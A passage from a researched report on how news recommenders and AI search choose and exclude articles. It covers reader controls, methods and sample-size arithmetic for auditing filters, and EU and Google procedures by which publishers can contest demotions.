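A chosen site gains an advantage only when it has new content that Google considers relevant to the search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolling out Preferred Sources globally and announces Spotlighting subscriptions*. Outlets the reader didn't choose still appear next to it, and Gadget Hacks' *Google Preferred Sources in Search* calls the feature a nudge to the algorithm. A Millbrook resident who picked the Courier would be more likely to see its pool story after searching for the pool. The choice wouldn't help if Google hadn't indexed the story or if it judged the story irrelevant, and it couldn't remove an outlet the resident disliked.

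Google's figures for the feature are hard to interpret. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) said in August that people had chosen more than 600,000 different sources. But PPC Land points out that a site counts once whether one person or a million people picked it. Google also says that use grew more than sevenfold in 2026, but doesn't give the starting figure. It says people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred site, but this doesn't show that the feature causes more clicks, because people tend to choose sites they already like to read.

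Publishers know little more. In Digiday's *Without transparency, publishers can't tell if Google's Preferred Sources feature benefits them*, a head of search at one news publisher said the company had seen no meaningful traffic from the feature and couldn't track it. *Google emails site owners how many people chose them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google began emailing sites that number in October but had not added a report to Search Console, its tool for site owners. The Courier's editor might learn that 340 people had picked the paper, but not how many extra visits resulted.

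### Custom feeds and plain-language instructions

Bluesky, a social network, lets its users replace the ranking rule. Anyone with the skill can write a program that selects the posts in a feed by whatever rule they like, and other users can add that feed to their app and switch between several. A retired librarian in Millbrook could run a feed of every post that links to the Courier or the county paper, newest first, with no quality score.

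This gives readers more power than a block or a list of favourites, but most will use it to choose somebody else's rule. The librarian's judgment then replaces the company's, and the librarian could drop the Courier without telling anyone. A custom feed also can't show an article that nobody has posted on the network, and Bluesky's own moderation still applies to posts. Users have created tens of thousands of feeds, but that figure, like Google's count of sources, is a better measure of how varied the choices are than of how many people read them.

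Most readers can't write a program but could describe what they want in a sentence. Loew announced that Discover users would be able to tell Google in their own words what they wanted more or less of, and that the feed would adjust immediately and save those preferences. Google's examples include a request for weekend road trips "but no camping". A resident could type "everything about Millbrook council, even if it's dull", which no list of blocked words could express.

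However, when a reader asks for "fewer sensational headlines," Google's system still decides what is sensational, so the reader only partly sets the standard of quality. Requests also can't be relied on to correct the system's own biases, since telling language models not to be biased did little to change which outlets they favored. And if Discover's eligibility check has excluded the Courier, asking for council news won't bring up the paper's stories. Google has not said how many people write such requests.

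| Control | What it changes | What it can't reach | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked words and outlets | Removes subjects or whole outlets | Misleading wording; articles already excluded | No public figures |
| Preferred Sources | Raises chosen sites when they are relevant | Outlets the reader dislikes; sites Google hasn't indexed | More than 600,000 sources chosen, by an unknown number of people |
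| Custom feeds on Bluesky | Replaces the ranking rule | Articles nobody posted; the network's moderation | Tens of thousands of feeds, with unclear readership |
| Plain-language requests in Discover | Adjusts topics and links | Eligibility rules; how the software interprets the request | No public figures |

All of these controls work only within limits the company has set, except where the law gives readers a right to change their feed. None lets a reader see or change the threshold at which the company's classifier excludes an article.

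Harambam and colleagues (2019), in *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, asked readers what they wanted from controls. They held four sessions in which 21 Dutch news readers tried and discussed a prototype recommender. Readers could control what data it used about them, how it chose articles and what it finally showed. They most valued a profile they could understand, with their reading history and adjustable preferences, together with some influence over the algorithm. They preferred controls that helped them reach their own goals. Some doubted that the controls did anything.

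A group of 21 can't show how common these opinions are, but their doubts were reasonable. A person who moves a slider and sees a slightly different feed can't tell whether the slider caused the change. Kagi's count of hidden stories helps with this, and Google could similarly list the articles that a typed request added or removed.

### Overriding the reader on political news

The news app Particle lets readers choose their subjects but decides the spread of sources itself. Its co-founder Sara Beykpour told IBM that a reader who wants only entertainment in the main feed can have it. For stories with a political element, though, the company makes sure that the sources are varied, so that readers "always get a broad perspective".

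Natali Helberger, a Dutch scholar of media law, argues in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that what a recommender ought to do depends on which idea of democracy it serves. In a liberal model, it should help individuals pursue their own interests, so their preferences come first. In a participatory model, citizens should take an active part in public life, which requires some news they might not have picked. In a deliberative model, they have to encounter and weigh opposing views. Particle's rule fits the deliberative model best.

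The case for the rule is that political news affects people other than its reader. Someone who regrets nothing about reading only one side still votes on other people's taxes and schools, so their satisfaction can't settle the matter alone. Considered preferences also don't reliably produce variety. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by what the person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool was small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it, so people may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. But TailorMadeTimes users could always read both versions of a story, and they also mostly stuck to their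 own side's.

The first objection is that this approach doesn't respect the reader. Someone who has thought about it and chosen three newspapers has exercised exactly the kind of judgment that the autonomy argument values, and the company overrules that choice. The company also has to decide which stories are political and which outlets make up the spectrum. Particle, for instance, leaves out what it considers extreme fringes, so its staff decide the limits of its "broad perspective". A story about vaccines or a school library could be classed as political or not, and a rule that always looks for two sides may give a weak claim more prominence than it deserves.

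It's also uncertain how much good the variety does. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues reported that they had paid Americans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from the other political side, and that the Republicans became more conservative. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month and found that they learned new facts and moderated some of their views. Chopra and colleagues pooled experiments that changed how much news people consumed or which side it came from, and found an average effect on polarisation close to zero. These findings equally weaken the case for an override and the fear that readers who choose their own sources will damage democracy.

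Whether an override is acceptable seems to depend largely on its form. Particle, an app meant to show several perspectives, adds sources to a story the reader has already opened. The reader can see the additions and ignore them, so this interferes much less with their choices than secretly removing articles from the outlets they chose would. Letting readers turn the additions off would answer most of the remaining objection, but the rule would then miss the people it was meant to reach.

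Milli and colleagues tested a gentler form. In their survey, people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" for each tweet, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the selection had much less hostile content and didn't shift towards the reader's own side. The reader's stated preferences still came first, and the public interest counted only where the reader had expressed no preference. In 2018, Harambam, Helberger and Joris van Hoboken had proposed another option, letting readers switch between recommenders with different characters. One of them, the "Diplomat", would bring news from the other side to anyone who asked for it.

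A rule about varied sources also works only when several outlets cover a story. Only the Courier reported the Millbrook pool closure, so Particle would have no other article to show beside it. If the app required varied sources before showing a political story, it would have to leave out the council's decision.

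## How to audit a filter's editorial judgments

Anyone with a phone can list the stories a news filter shows. To judge the filter's choices, an auditor also needs to know which candidate articles it left out, and companies rarely publish that. Zhang and colleagues could record only the citations in an AI search product's answers, and they note that the product may process many pages before it cites a few.

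This gap was central to a dispute over Apple News in early 2026. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, examined 620 stories from the app's busy morning slots in January. According to MacDailyNews (2026), the group counted 440 from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, then complained to Apple that the app had "suppressed" conservative outlets.

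To show suppression, the group would have needed to know which conservative articles Apple could have used and turned down. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) reported that the app's editors at the time chose from 100 to 200 pitches a day and featured only articles in Apple's own format. If Apple still works that way, January's pitches would be much better evidence than January's top stories, because they would show whether an outlet that was never featured has a grievance over good stories Apple turned down or had pitched nothing.

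### What each method can establish

An auditor without the company's help can start with scripted test accounts, often called sock puppets. Software opens the app or types a question as a reader would, then records the result. If two accounts differ only in location, any consistent difference between their feeds comes from location. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) suggests using such bots to test a newsroom's own goals, such as making sure no reader misses the subjects its editors consider important. But the results describe invented readers, and an account with three days of scripted clicks may get a different feed from someone who has used the app for six years.

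Real readers can donate screenshots, browsing records or conversations. These show what they received, though volunteers may differ from other readers. A Millbrook resident's donated feed also won't contain the pool story if the filter withheld it.

To find out why a filter chose an article, an auditor has to control the filter's inputs. Changing the outlet's name on an article can show whether the name affected the choice. Khan and colleagues advise testing models under conditions close to actual use. That is difficult for outside researchers, who can give a test article to a language model but can't insert one into Google Discover. Swapping names also doesn't show how many real articles have been put at a disadvantage.

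Comparing a filter's output with the articles it could have chosen is the closest an outsider can get to seeing what it omits. With Kagi News, for example, anyone could collect a day's articles from the feeds on its public list and note which ones the briefing left out. But they couldn't tell from this comparison whether the Courier's pool story was missing because 12 bigger stories filled the category, because the software judged it low quality, or because the feed failed that morning.

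An auditor with access to company data can find out why a filter removed an article if the company logs each article's score and the step that removed it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) used a platform's internal data to audit the gaps between what readers prefer, what a news recommender shows them and what they read. Even with that access, it makes no claims about causal effects or ideology. Logs don't show what a filter would have done with another threshold or another name on the article. The company also chooses which records to share, except where researchers have a legal right to them.

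An inspector working inside the company could run label swaps on the live filter, change its threshold and read the model's instructions. Large platforms in the European Union already have to undergo independent audits under the Digital Services Act. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the published audit reports and found that the auditors' approaches were inconsistent and that none of their methods could assess complex algorithms. It attributes this to auditing traditions from financial reporting and IT controls, which developed for systems that hardly change. An auditor from that tradition could confirm that a company has a clickbait policy without reading any of the articles the filter excluded.

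### The Apple News audit

Bandy and Diakopoulos combined several of these methods in a 2019 audit of Apple News, which then had about 85 million monthly users. They compared two sections of the American app. Apple's editors chose the five Top Stories, and an algorithm chose up to six Trending Stories.

The researchers first studied how the Trending section worked, because that would determine how many phones they had to watch. A simulated iPhone checked the section every two minutes for 24 hours and found that the list changed every 20 minutes on average. To test for location, they kept one simulated phone at Apple's headquarters and virtually moved another through all 50 state capitals, and the two lists matched every time.

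A simulated phone has no reading history, so they also needed real phones to test for personalisation. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $4 each to take a screenshot at the same moment, on the hour. Of the 83 screenshots taken on time, 74 contained only headlines that were also on the simulated phone. The other nine each had one extra headline from the simulated phone's previous list, so the workers' phones were probably slow to update. One simulated phone could therefore represent the whole country, apart from people who had blocked an outlet. It collected stories for 62 days.

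| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the ten most common | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Average time on display | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

Bandy and Diakopoulos also calculated how evenly each section used its sources. If pᵢ is source i's share of the stories and S is the number of sources,

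evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

The result is 1 if every source appears equally often. The editors scored 0.780 and the algorithm 0.689. The editors' selection was about as varied as one that used 33 sources equally, and the algorithm's was about as varied as one that used 21.

The editors ran more stories about policy and foreign affairs, while the algorithm ran more about celebrities. The editors also used regional newspapers such as the Miami Herald when relevant, but none of the algorithm's sources was regional. The editors would have been unlikely to run a story from the Courier, and the algorithm probably would never have run one.

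This doesn't show that the algorithm was worse at its task. A section called Trending is supposed to show what is popular, so many stories from CNN or about Kate Middleton may mean that the algorithm worked as intended. The study also had no list of the articles that either section left out, so there was no way to estimate how many of those were good.

### Which outlets AI search cites

Most recent audits of AI news selection count citations. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) started from a known set of articles and asked four assistants about Canadian journalism. The audits differ in where their questions came from and what they compared the answers with.

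| Audit | Source of the questions | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPR | 100 news queries written by an AI model | Other AI tools and outlets' popularity in the UK | On average, one outlet got 34% of a tool's news citations |
| *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* | 24,069 real conversations | Ratings of outlets' leaning and quality | 20 outlets got 67% of OpenAI's news citations |
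| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 scripted queries | Google and Bing results | Citations were less concentrated than search results |
| Carragher | Google's "People Also Ask" questions | Outlets' web traffic | Citations were typically 1.2 to 2.1 times as concentrated as traffic |
| Bridgman and Owen | 140 Canadian news articles | The original articles | 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source |

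The findings of Zhang and colleagues and of Carragher seem to conflict, but they could both be true because they use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues counted websites of every kind and compared them with the first page of search results. Carragher counted only news outlets and compared them with the visits those outlets receive. AI products could therefore cite a wider range of sites than Google lists and a narrower range of newspapers than people read. Neither baseline is a standard of quality. A filter that matched the traffic in Carragher's data, for example, would take 40% of its British news from one broadcaster, the BBC.

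Carragher also found that AI systems' rankings of news outlets are more alike than popularity can explain. If traffic were the only thing linking the rankings, they would correlate at about 0.26, but they correlate at 0.65. This is good evidence of a shared preference, whether in the language models or in the search indexes behind them.

The choice of measure can also change which product looks worse. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Google's 20 most-cited outlets got 31.9% of its news citations and Perplexity's got 28.5%, so Google seems more concentrated. But the Gini index, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, is higher for Perplexity, at 0.77 compared with 0.69. Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, compared with Google's 881, and those rarely cited outlets raise its index. An auditor who relied on the index would rate Perplexity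 worse for occasionally citing papers like the Courier.

IPPR's small sample supports its large percentages better than its small ones. The 58% figure for the Guardian in ChatGPT's answers has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The claim in the press release's headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC rests on three answers that used GB News and none that used the BBC. A source used in 3% of a tool's answers would be missing from a sample of 100 about one time in 20. The BBC's attempts to block AI companies are better evidence that its absence was not due to chance.

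Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that the Guardian received 27% of ChatGPT's news links. The earlier figure is a percentage of answers rather than links, so both are correct. Tobitt also reports that IPPR counted only citations within the text. Auditors who count citations learn nothing from answers that have none, and Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

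Auditors can avoid the problem of invented questions by using real conversations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* analyzes 1,534 comparisons in which users picked the better of two answers to their own question. Users preferred longer answers, but neither the political leaning nor the rated quality of the cited news outlets had a significant effect on their choice. A company therefore can't assume its sources are well chosen just because users are satisfied.

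Bridgman and Owen could see when an assistant used a story without crediting it. Gemini's answers covered an article's distinctive reporting 81% of the time but credited the source only 6% of the time. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, all four assistants named it in 74% to 97% of answers, so they could give credit but usually didn't unless asked. However, the questions were about articles the researchers had already chosen, so we can learn little from the test about which news an assistant would select on its own.

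Their larger test, run without web search, shows how a pool of stories can introduce its own bias. For each day over about two years, they took the two English stories and one French story that the largest number of national outlets had posted about. The Millbrook pool closure would have been left out, because only the Courier covered it, and the Courier isn't a national outlet. An auditor who chooses stories this way can't detect whether a filter neglects local news.

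Totals across several products can mislead too. In that test, the assistants named CBC News as a source 238 times and the Montreal Gazette once, but Grok alone produced 95% of all such mentions, so the ranking mostly reflects which outlets Grok named.

### A protocol

An auditor with a candidate pool and a record of the filter's decisions could proceed as follows.

1. Write the standard down before looking at any results. "No clickbait" is too vague. Raters can apply "the headline gives the main fact, unless the outlet's regular readers could infer it".
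2. Draw random samples of excluded articles and of articles that the filter let through, separately for each group of outlets.
3. Have a mixed panel rate the articles against the standard, without seeing the outlet's name or the filter's decision.
4. Estimate the false-exclusion rate for each group, meaning the share of its good articles that the filter excluded.
5. Run some of the articles through the filter again under other outlets' names.
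6. Repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or the threshold.

The second step needs both samples because excluded articles alone show only how many exclusions were mistakes. Suppose a filter excludes 1,000 of 10,000 articles from local newspapers. The panel rates 200 of the excluded articles and finds 40% of them good, which suggests 400 false exclusions. It also rates 200 of the other 9,000 and finds 90% good, which suggests that the filter kept 8,100 good articles. The estimated false-exclusion rate is therefore 400 out of 8,500 good articles, or 4.7%.

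Raters may still recognize an outlet after its name is hidden in the third step. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had a language model assess articles without their sources, and checked that it couldn't identify 60 of the websites from the text. Auditors can likewise ask human raters to guess each article's source, and report results separately for the articles they guessed correctly. But a story about Millbrook council will always look like local news, and removing the place names would remove much of what makes it worth reading.

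The last step matters because, as IPPR (2026) warns, AI sourcing "can change overnight". Apple News may be an example. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026), published by the Media Research Center, which also produced the January study, counted eight top stories, or about 2%, from right-leaning outlets after that study drew attention. The timing suggests that Apple responded, but the eight stories could also reflect a different month's news. Rerunning the filter on a fixed set of old articles would show which explanation is right. The auditor also needs new articles, since publishers change their headlines.

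### How many articles to rate

Suppose an auditor suspects that a filter excludes 10% of good articles from local newspapers and 5% of those from national ones. With a simple random sample, the number of good articles needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-exclusion rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 good articles per group. If 90% of the candidates are good, the panel has to rate about 480 articles per group. With two groups and five raters for each article, the total is 4,800 ratings.

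Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000 good articles per group.

Sampling the excluded articles separately saves a lot of work, because false exclusions are rare in a sample of all articles. In the example of 10,000 local articles, the 400 ratings give a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points if the auditor had drawn 400 articles from the whole pool. The auditor has to see the exclusions to do this, which is another reason to want the company's logs.

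The figure of 430 also holds only if each article is independent of the others. Articles from one newspaper share a style, and a filter may treat them alike. If the auditor takes 43 articles from each newspaper and the correlation between decisions on the same paper's articles is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 42 × 0.05, or 3.1. The auditor would then need about 1,340 articles from 31 newspapers instead of 430 from ten, but could reduce that total by taking fewer articles from each of a larger number of newspapers.

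A small newspaper can rarely find out from an audit how a filter treats it. If the Courier publishes 20 good articles a week, it will take five months to reach 430, and the company may have replaced the model by then. An audit is more likely to show that a filter treats local newspapers badly as a group.

### Who sits on the panel

The protocol counts an exclusion as false only if the panel likes the article, so whoever picks the panel also picks the quality standard. Suppose a filter considers 1,000 articles from local newspapers and 1,000 from national ones, and excludes 100 of each. Two panels rate them all, with these invented results:

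| Panel | Good local articles excluded | Good national articles excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Local residents | 90 of 900 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

The filter treats both groups equally by the journalists' ratings, but by the residents' ratings it is twice as likely to exclude a good local article as a good one from the other group. The residents don't mind headlines such as "Council decides future of Millbrook pool". Rating more articles won't settle this, because the panels disagree about what a good headline is.

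An audit can hide the outlets' names and still depend on one organisation's standard of quality. Eldifrawi and colleagues withheld the names but used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as the correct answers for each website, so their accuracy scores measure agreement with that organisation.

One solution is to choose the panel that fits what the company promises. A company that offers "less of what you regret reading" should ask its readers, and one that offers accurate reporting should ask people who can check facts. This is simple and easy to defend, but many companies promise only "quality", which leaves the choice of panel open.

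An auditor could instead combine everyone into one panel and take a majority vote. But if the panel mirrors the national population, people from towns like Millbrook will be a small minority, and their opinion of local headlines will rarely decide a rating.

A stricter rule, similar to the one Community Notes uses, counts an article as good only if groups that usually disagree both accept it. If a filter excluded such an article, the company would find it hard to dispute that this was a mistake. But if the residents in the example accept everything the journalists accept, the rule gives the same result as the journalists' panel, and the audit doesn't count the exclusions that only the residents consider wrong.

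Reporting the results under several benchmarks seems best for an audit meant for the public. This costs more, and it lets each side quote whichever figure suits it. The auditor can limit such selective quoting by naming the main benchmark in the first step, before anyone knows the results.

A second benchmark is useful because benchmarks can label the same outlet differently. In the Apple News dispute, the Media Research Center counted the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Guardian as left-leaning. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* puts all three in the centre, because it classifies outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. By that measure, 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. Relabelling only the Associated Press as left-leaning would raise the left-leaning share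 to about 27%.

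## How readers and publishers can contest a decision

An audit may show that a filter treats local newspapers badly as a group, but the Courier's editor also wants people to read the pool story. To contest a single exclusion, a publisher or reader needs notice of it, a reason specific enough to dispute, a reviewer who can reverse the decision, and a remedy that repairs some of the damage.

Nobody can appeal against a decision they don't know about. An editor also needs to know the reason for the decision to tell whether to defend the headline, the facts or the newspaper. The reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision because a company can ignore advice. The remedy also has to arrive in time. If a filter blocks a story about a pool that will close in March and restores it in April, residents can't use the story to object to the closure.

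### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has rules on all four requirements, but many of these rules apply only to certain types of service. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and makes it public, as a social network does. An online search engine takes a query on any subject and searches, in principle, all websites. Either is "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated it as such.

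| Article | Services covered | What a publisher gets | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services, including search engines | Published rules on what the service restricts and how | The same |
| 17 | Hosting services, including online platforms | A statement of reasons for a removal or demotion | Nothing, unless the reader posted the content |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small companies' | A free internal complaint, for at least six months | A complaint about their own posts or reports |
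| 21 | As for Article 20 | An independent dispute body | The same, for their own posts or reports |
| 27 | As for Article 20 | The main criteria used for ranking | The same, and access to any ranking options on offer |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Nothing directly | A feed that doesn't use profiling |
| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Nothing directly, but approved researchers can get data | The same |

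Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, covers demotion as well as removal. If the Courier posts its pool story on a social network and the network demotes it as clickbait, the network must tell the newspaper by the time the demotion begins. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. If relevant, it must also state where the demotion applies and for how long. Such a notice would meet the first two requirements well.

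But a platform owes these reasons only when it restricts something for being illegal or for breaking its terms. If the terms say "we demote clickbait", the Courier should get a statement. If a ranking model gives lower scores to headlines that resemble clickbait, the platform can argue that it applied no rule and only expected readers to prefer other stories, even though the Courier loses the same readers. The platform's argument seems weak if software demotes every headline that scores above a clickbait threshold, since that is effectively a rule. It is stronger if the clickbait score is one of hundreds of signals in a ranking formula.

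Article 20 gives a reviewer the power to reverse the decision. The platform must restore the story if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it can't leave the review entirely to software. But the reviewer works for the company that made the decision. National regulators certify the dispute bodies under Article 21, which must be independent but can't impose a settlement. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* states that the company is not bound by these bodies' decisions. A publisher that wants an independent and binding decision has to go to court.

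A dispute body charges a publisher nothing or a nominal fee. If the publisher wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the publisher's reasonable expenses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case.

These procedures do much less for readers. A reader who reports the pool story can complain if the platform leaves it up, and Google says this covers reports under its own policies as well as reports of illegal content. If the platform hides the story, a reader who would have liked to read it has no equivalent complaint, because the dispute bodies hear only from people to whom the platform addressed a decision. Companies already hear more about bad articles they show than about good ones they hide, and these procedures add to the imbalance.

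Article 27 benefits readers by requiring a platform to publish its most significant ranking criteria and explain their relative importance. A Millbrook resident might learn that "headline quality" matters, but not that the Courier's headline scored 0.64 and the threshold was 0.6. Article 38 requires a feed that doesn't use profiling, and the version reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* also covers very large search engines. A quality classifier can still filter the feed without profiling because it can score a headline without knowing anything about the reader, so the pool story could be missing from both feeds.

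Under Article 40, approved researchers can request a very large service's internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work and publish their results free of charge. A university could use this route to get the exclusion logs needed for an audit of local news, if it can present the problem as a systemic risk. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, for example to protect trade secrets, and the regulator then decides. Neither the Courier nor its readers can make such a request themselves.

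### News apps and AI assistants

The Act's definitions fit a social network much better than a news filter that collects articles for itself. Kagi News reads publishers' feeds, but the publishers haven't asked it to store anything, so it probably isn't an online platform under the Act. An app that invites publishers to upload their articles has more of a platform's features. But Articles 20, 21 and 27 don't apply to companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless the service is very large. Many new apps would be exempt.

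An AI assistant that searches the web closely resembles a search engine, since the definition of a search engine allows results "in any format". But classifying it as one would not give the Courier a right to receive reasons for a decision or to file an internal complaint, because those duties apply to hosts and platforms. If the Commission also designated the assistant as very large, researchers could request data from it.

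Google Discover doesn't fit either definition neatly, because readers don't type a query and publishers don't upload articles. Google offers the outside dispute procedure only for services that count as online platforms under the Act. A newspaper might therefore have a right to reasons when a social network demotes its post, but not when Discover drops the same article.

### What complaint figures can show

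Platforms must publish how many disputes went to outside bodies, how they ended, the median time they took and how often the platform carried out the body's decision. They must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. These duties cover all content, from counterfeit goods to harassment. The Act doesn't require a separate count for news, so the totals can't show how often platforms restore good articles they wrongly demoted as clickbait.

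Even a separate count would be easy to misread. Suppose a platform demotes 10,000 news articles, publishers complain about 100, and the platform reverses 60 of those decisions. Publishers could quote a 60% reversal rate, and the platform could reply that only 0.6% of its demotions were shown to be wrong, but neither figure is the error rate. If the platform judged all 100 complaints correctly, the share of wrong demotions could still be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, because nobody reviewed the other 9,900. Random samples, as in the audit protocol, would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

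### Notice before a restriction

Article 18 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) requires very large platforms to send recognised news organisations their reasons before removing content or restricting its visibility for breaking platform terms. Platforms must normally allow 24 hours for a reply and give these organisations' complaints priority. The article has applied since August 2025, according to *European Media Freedom Act*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA. ALIA stresses that Article 18 does not prevent removal, so the platform remains the reviewer.

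A chance to reply before a decision helps a newspaper more than an appeal afterward, because most people read a news story in its first day or two. The main objection to the rule is that, for a propaganda site, the 24 hours may cover most of the period in which people read its false story.

The dispute over who counts as media follows from this. Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’* explains that outlets must declare that, among other things, they disclose their owners, are editorially independent of governments and parties, follow a recognised system of editorial regulation, and have people review any AI-generated content. The platform then accepts or rejects the declaration. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) covers how the declaration process should work.

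Some critics fear that propaganda outlets will declare themselves independent. Others worry that freelancers and small websites that do real reporting will be excluded because they don't belong to a press council. Stricter checks would help with the first problem but make the second worse. Both groups have reason to dislike giving the platform a say in who counts as a journalist, since the journalist may want to challenge that platform.

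The regulators also describe the scope of Article 18 differently. Coimisiún na Meán includes search engines, while the European Commission refers only to very large online platforms. The Commission's description matches the Act's wording, so a newspaper may not receive advance notice from Google Search.

From May 2027, Article 20 of the same Act gives users a right to change the settings of devices and interfaces so that the media on offer match their preferences. But it concerns access to programmes, such as the channels on a television's home screen, so it won't help a reader find a newspaper article that a filter has excluded.

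### The inquiry into Google's site reputation policy

Publishers have had more success against Google by acting together under competition law. Their dispute concerned material, such as shopping voucher pages, that an outside company supplies and a newspaper publishes on its own website. Google's site reputation policy, introduced in 2024, targets such pages when they exploit the newspaper's reputation to rank higher in search. Google argues that this practice deceives searchers, while publishers say they need the money.

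In April 2025, media associations complained to the European Commission about "non-transparent manual penalty adjustments and inconsistent policy enforcement", according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). That November, the Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates how the largest technology companies deal with businesses that depend on them. CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content* explains that the Commission wanted to know whether Google gave publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to search. Google offered changes in 2026, but The Next Web (2026) reported in May that it had not published them in full.

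Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the outcome on 28 August. From 30 August, manual actions under this policy, which are penalties that Google's staff impose, no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section containing outside content from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. Manual actions still apply elsewhere.

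A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), but that word overstates the change. Voucher pages on a newspaper's site could still lose the benefit of the site's reputation, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that this separation might leave them ranked about where a demotion would. The Commission said it would monitor how Google applied the new rules, and it doesn't appear to have formally closed the inquiry since.

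Publishers in the area also gained a better procedure. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) quotes Google's promise to answer their reconsideration requests quickly and explain its reasoning in more detail. Eligible sites can then go to mediation, but Rijo notes that Google didn't say which sites are eligible, who would mediate or what would bind the company.

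The change came 16 months after the associations complained, and it took European trade groups and the threat of a fine of up to 10% of global turnover to achieve it. The Courier could hardly have done this alone. The publishers also knew what to complain about, because Google tells site owners when it takes a manual action against them.

### Google's and NewsGuard's own procedures

Google notifies site owners of manual actions through Search Console. According to Google's *Reconsideration requests*, the usual next step is to fix the problem and ask for another review, although a publisher can also argue that the action was a mistake. These requests cover manual actions and security warnings, but not lower rankings from automated systems. Those systems can also treat part of a website as a separate site, as Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains.

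Businesses in the European Economic Area can also appeal if their website doesn't appear in Google Search, but Google says meeting its conditions doesn't guarantee that it will index or rank any particular page. If the appeal fails, they can ask for mediation through a scheme run by CEDR, a British organisation. CEDR's *The Google Search Mediation Scheme* describes a free procedure, set up before the August changes, that includes up to seven hours of a mediator's time. But Google has to agree to take part, the mediator can't impose a decision, and the scheme excludes disputes about ranking. CEDR says 85% of mediations end in a settlement, but that figure comes from a general explanation of mediation, so it probably doesn't describe cases against Google.

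NewsGuard contacts outlets before it publishes a poor rating so that they can respond. Its editors can change the score, but they are reviewing their own organisation's work. A filter company that uses the score may also choose its own cutoff. Because NewsGuard rates whole sites, its procedure can't restore an individual article.

| Publisher's route | Notice | Reason | Who can reverse the decision | Remedy |
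|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | When the restriction starts, if it is for breaking the terms | Specific | The platform or a court | Restored visibility, perhaps too late |
| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Before the restriction | Specific | The platform | The platform may drop the restriction |
| Google manual action | In Search Console | The policy broken, with more detail in Europe | Google | Google lifts the penalty |
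| Google's automated ranking | None | General advice only | No appeal about ranking | The publisher changes the page and waits |
| NewsGuard rating | Before publication, if the outlet seems likely to fail a criterion | Criterion by criterion | NewsGuard | A corrected score |

None of these procedures notifies readers that they have missed an article.

### The pool headline in Ireland

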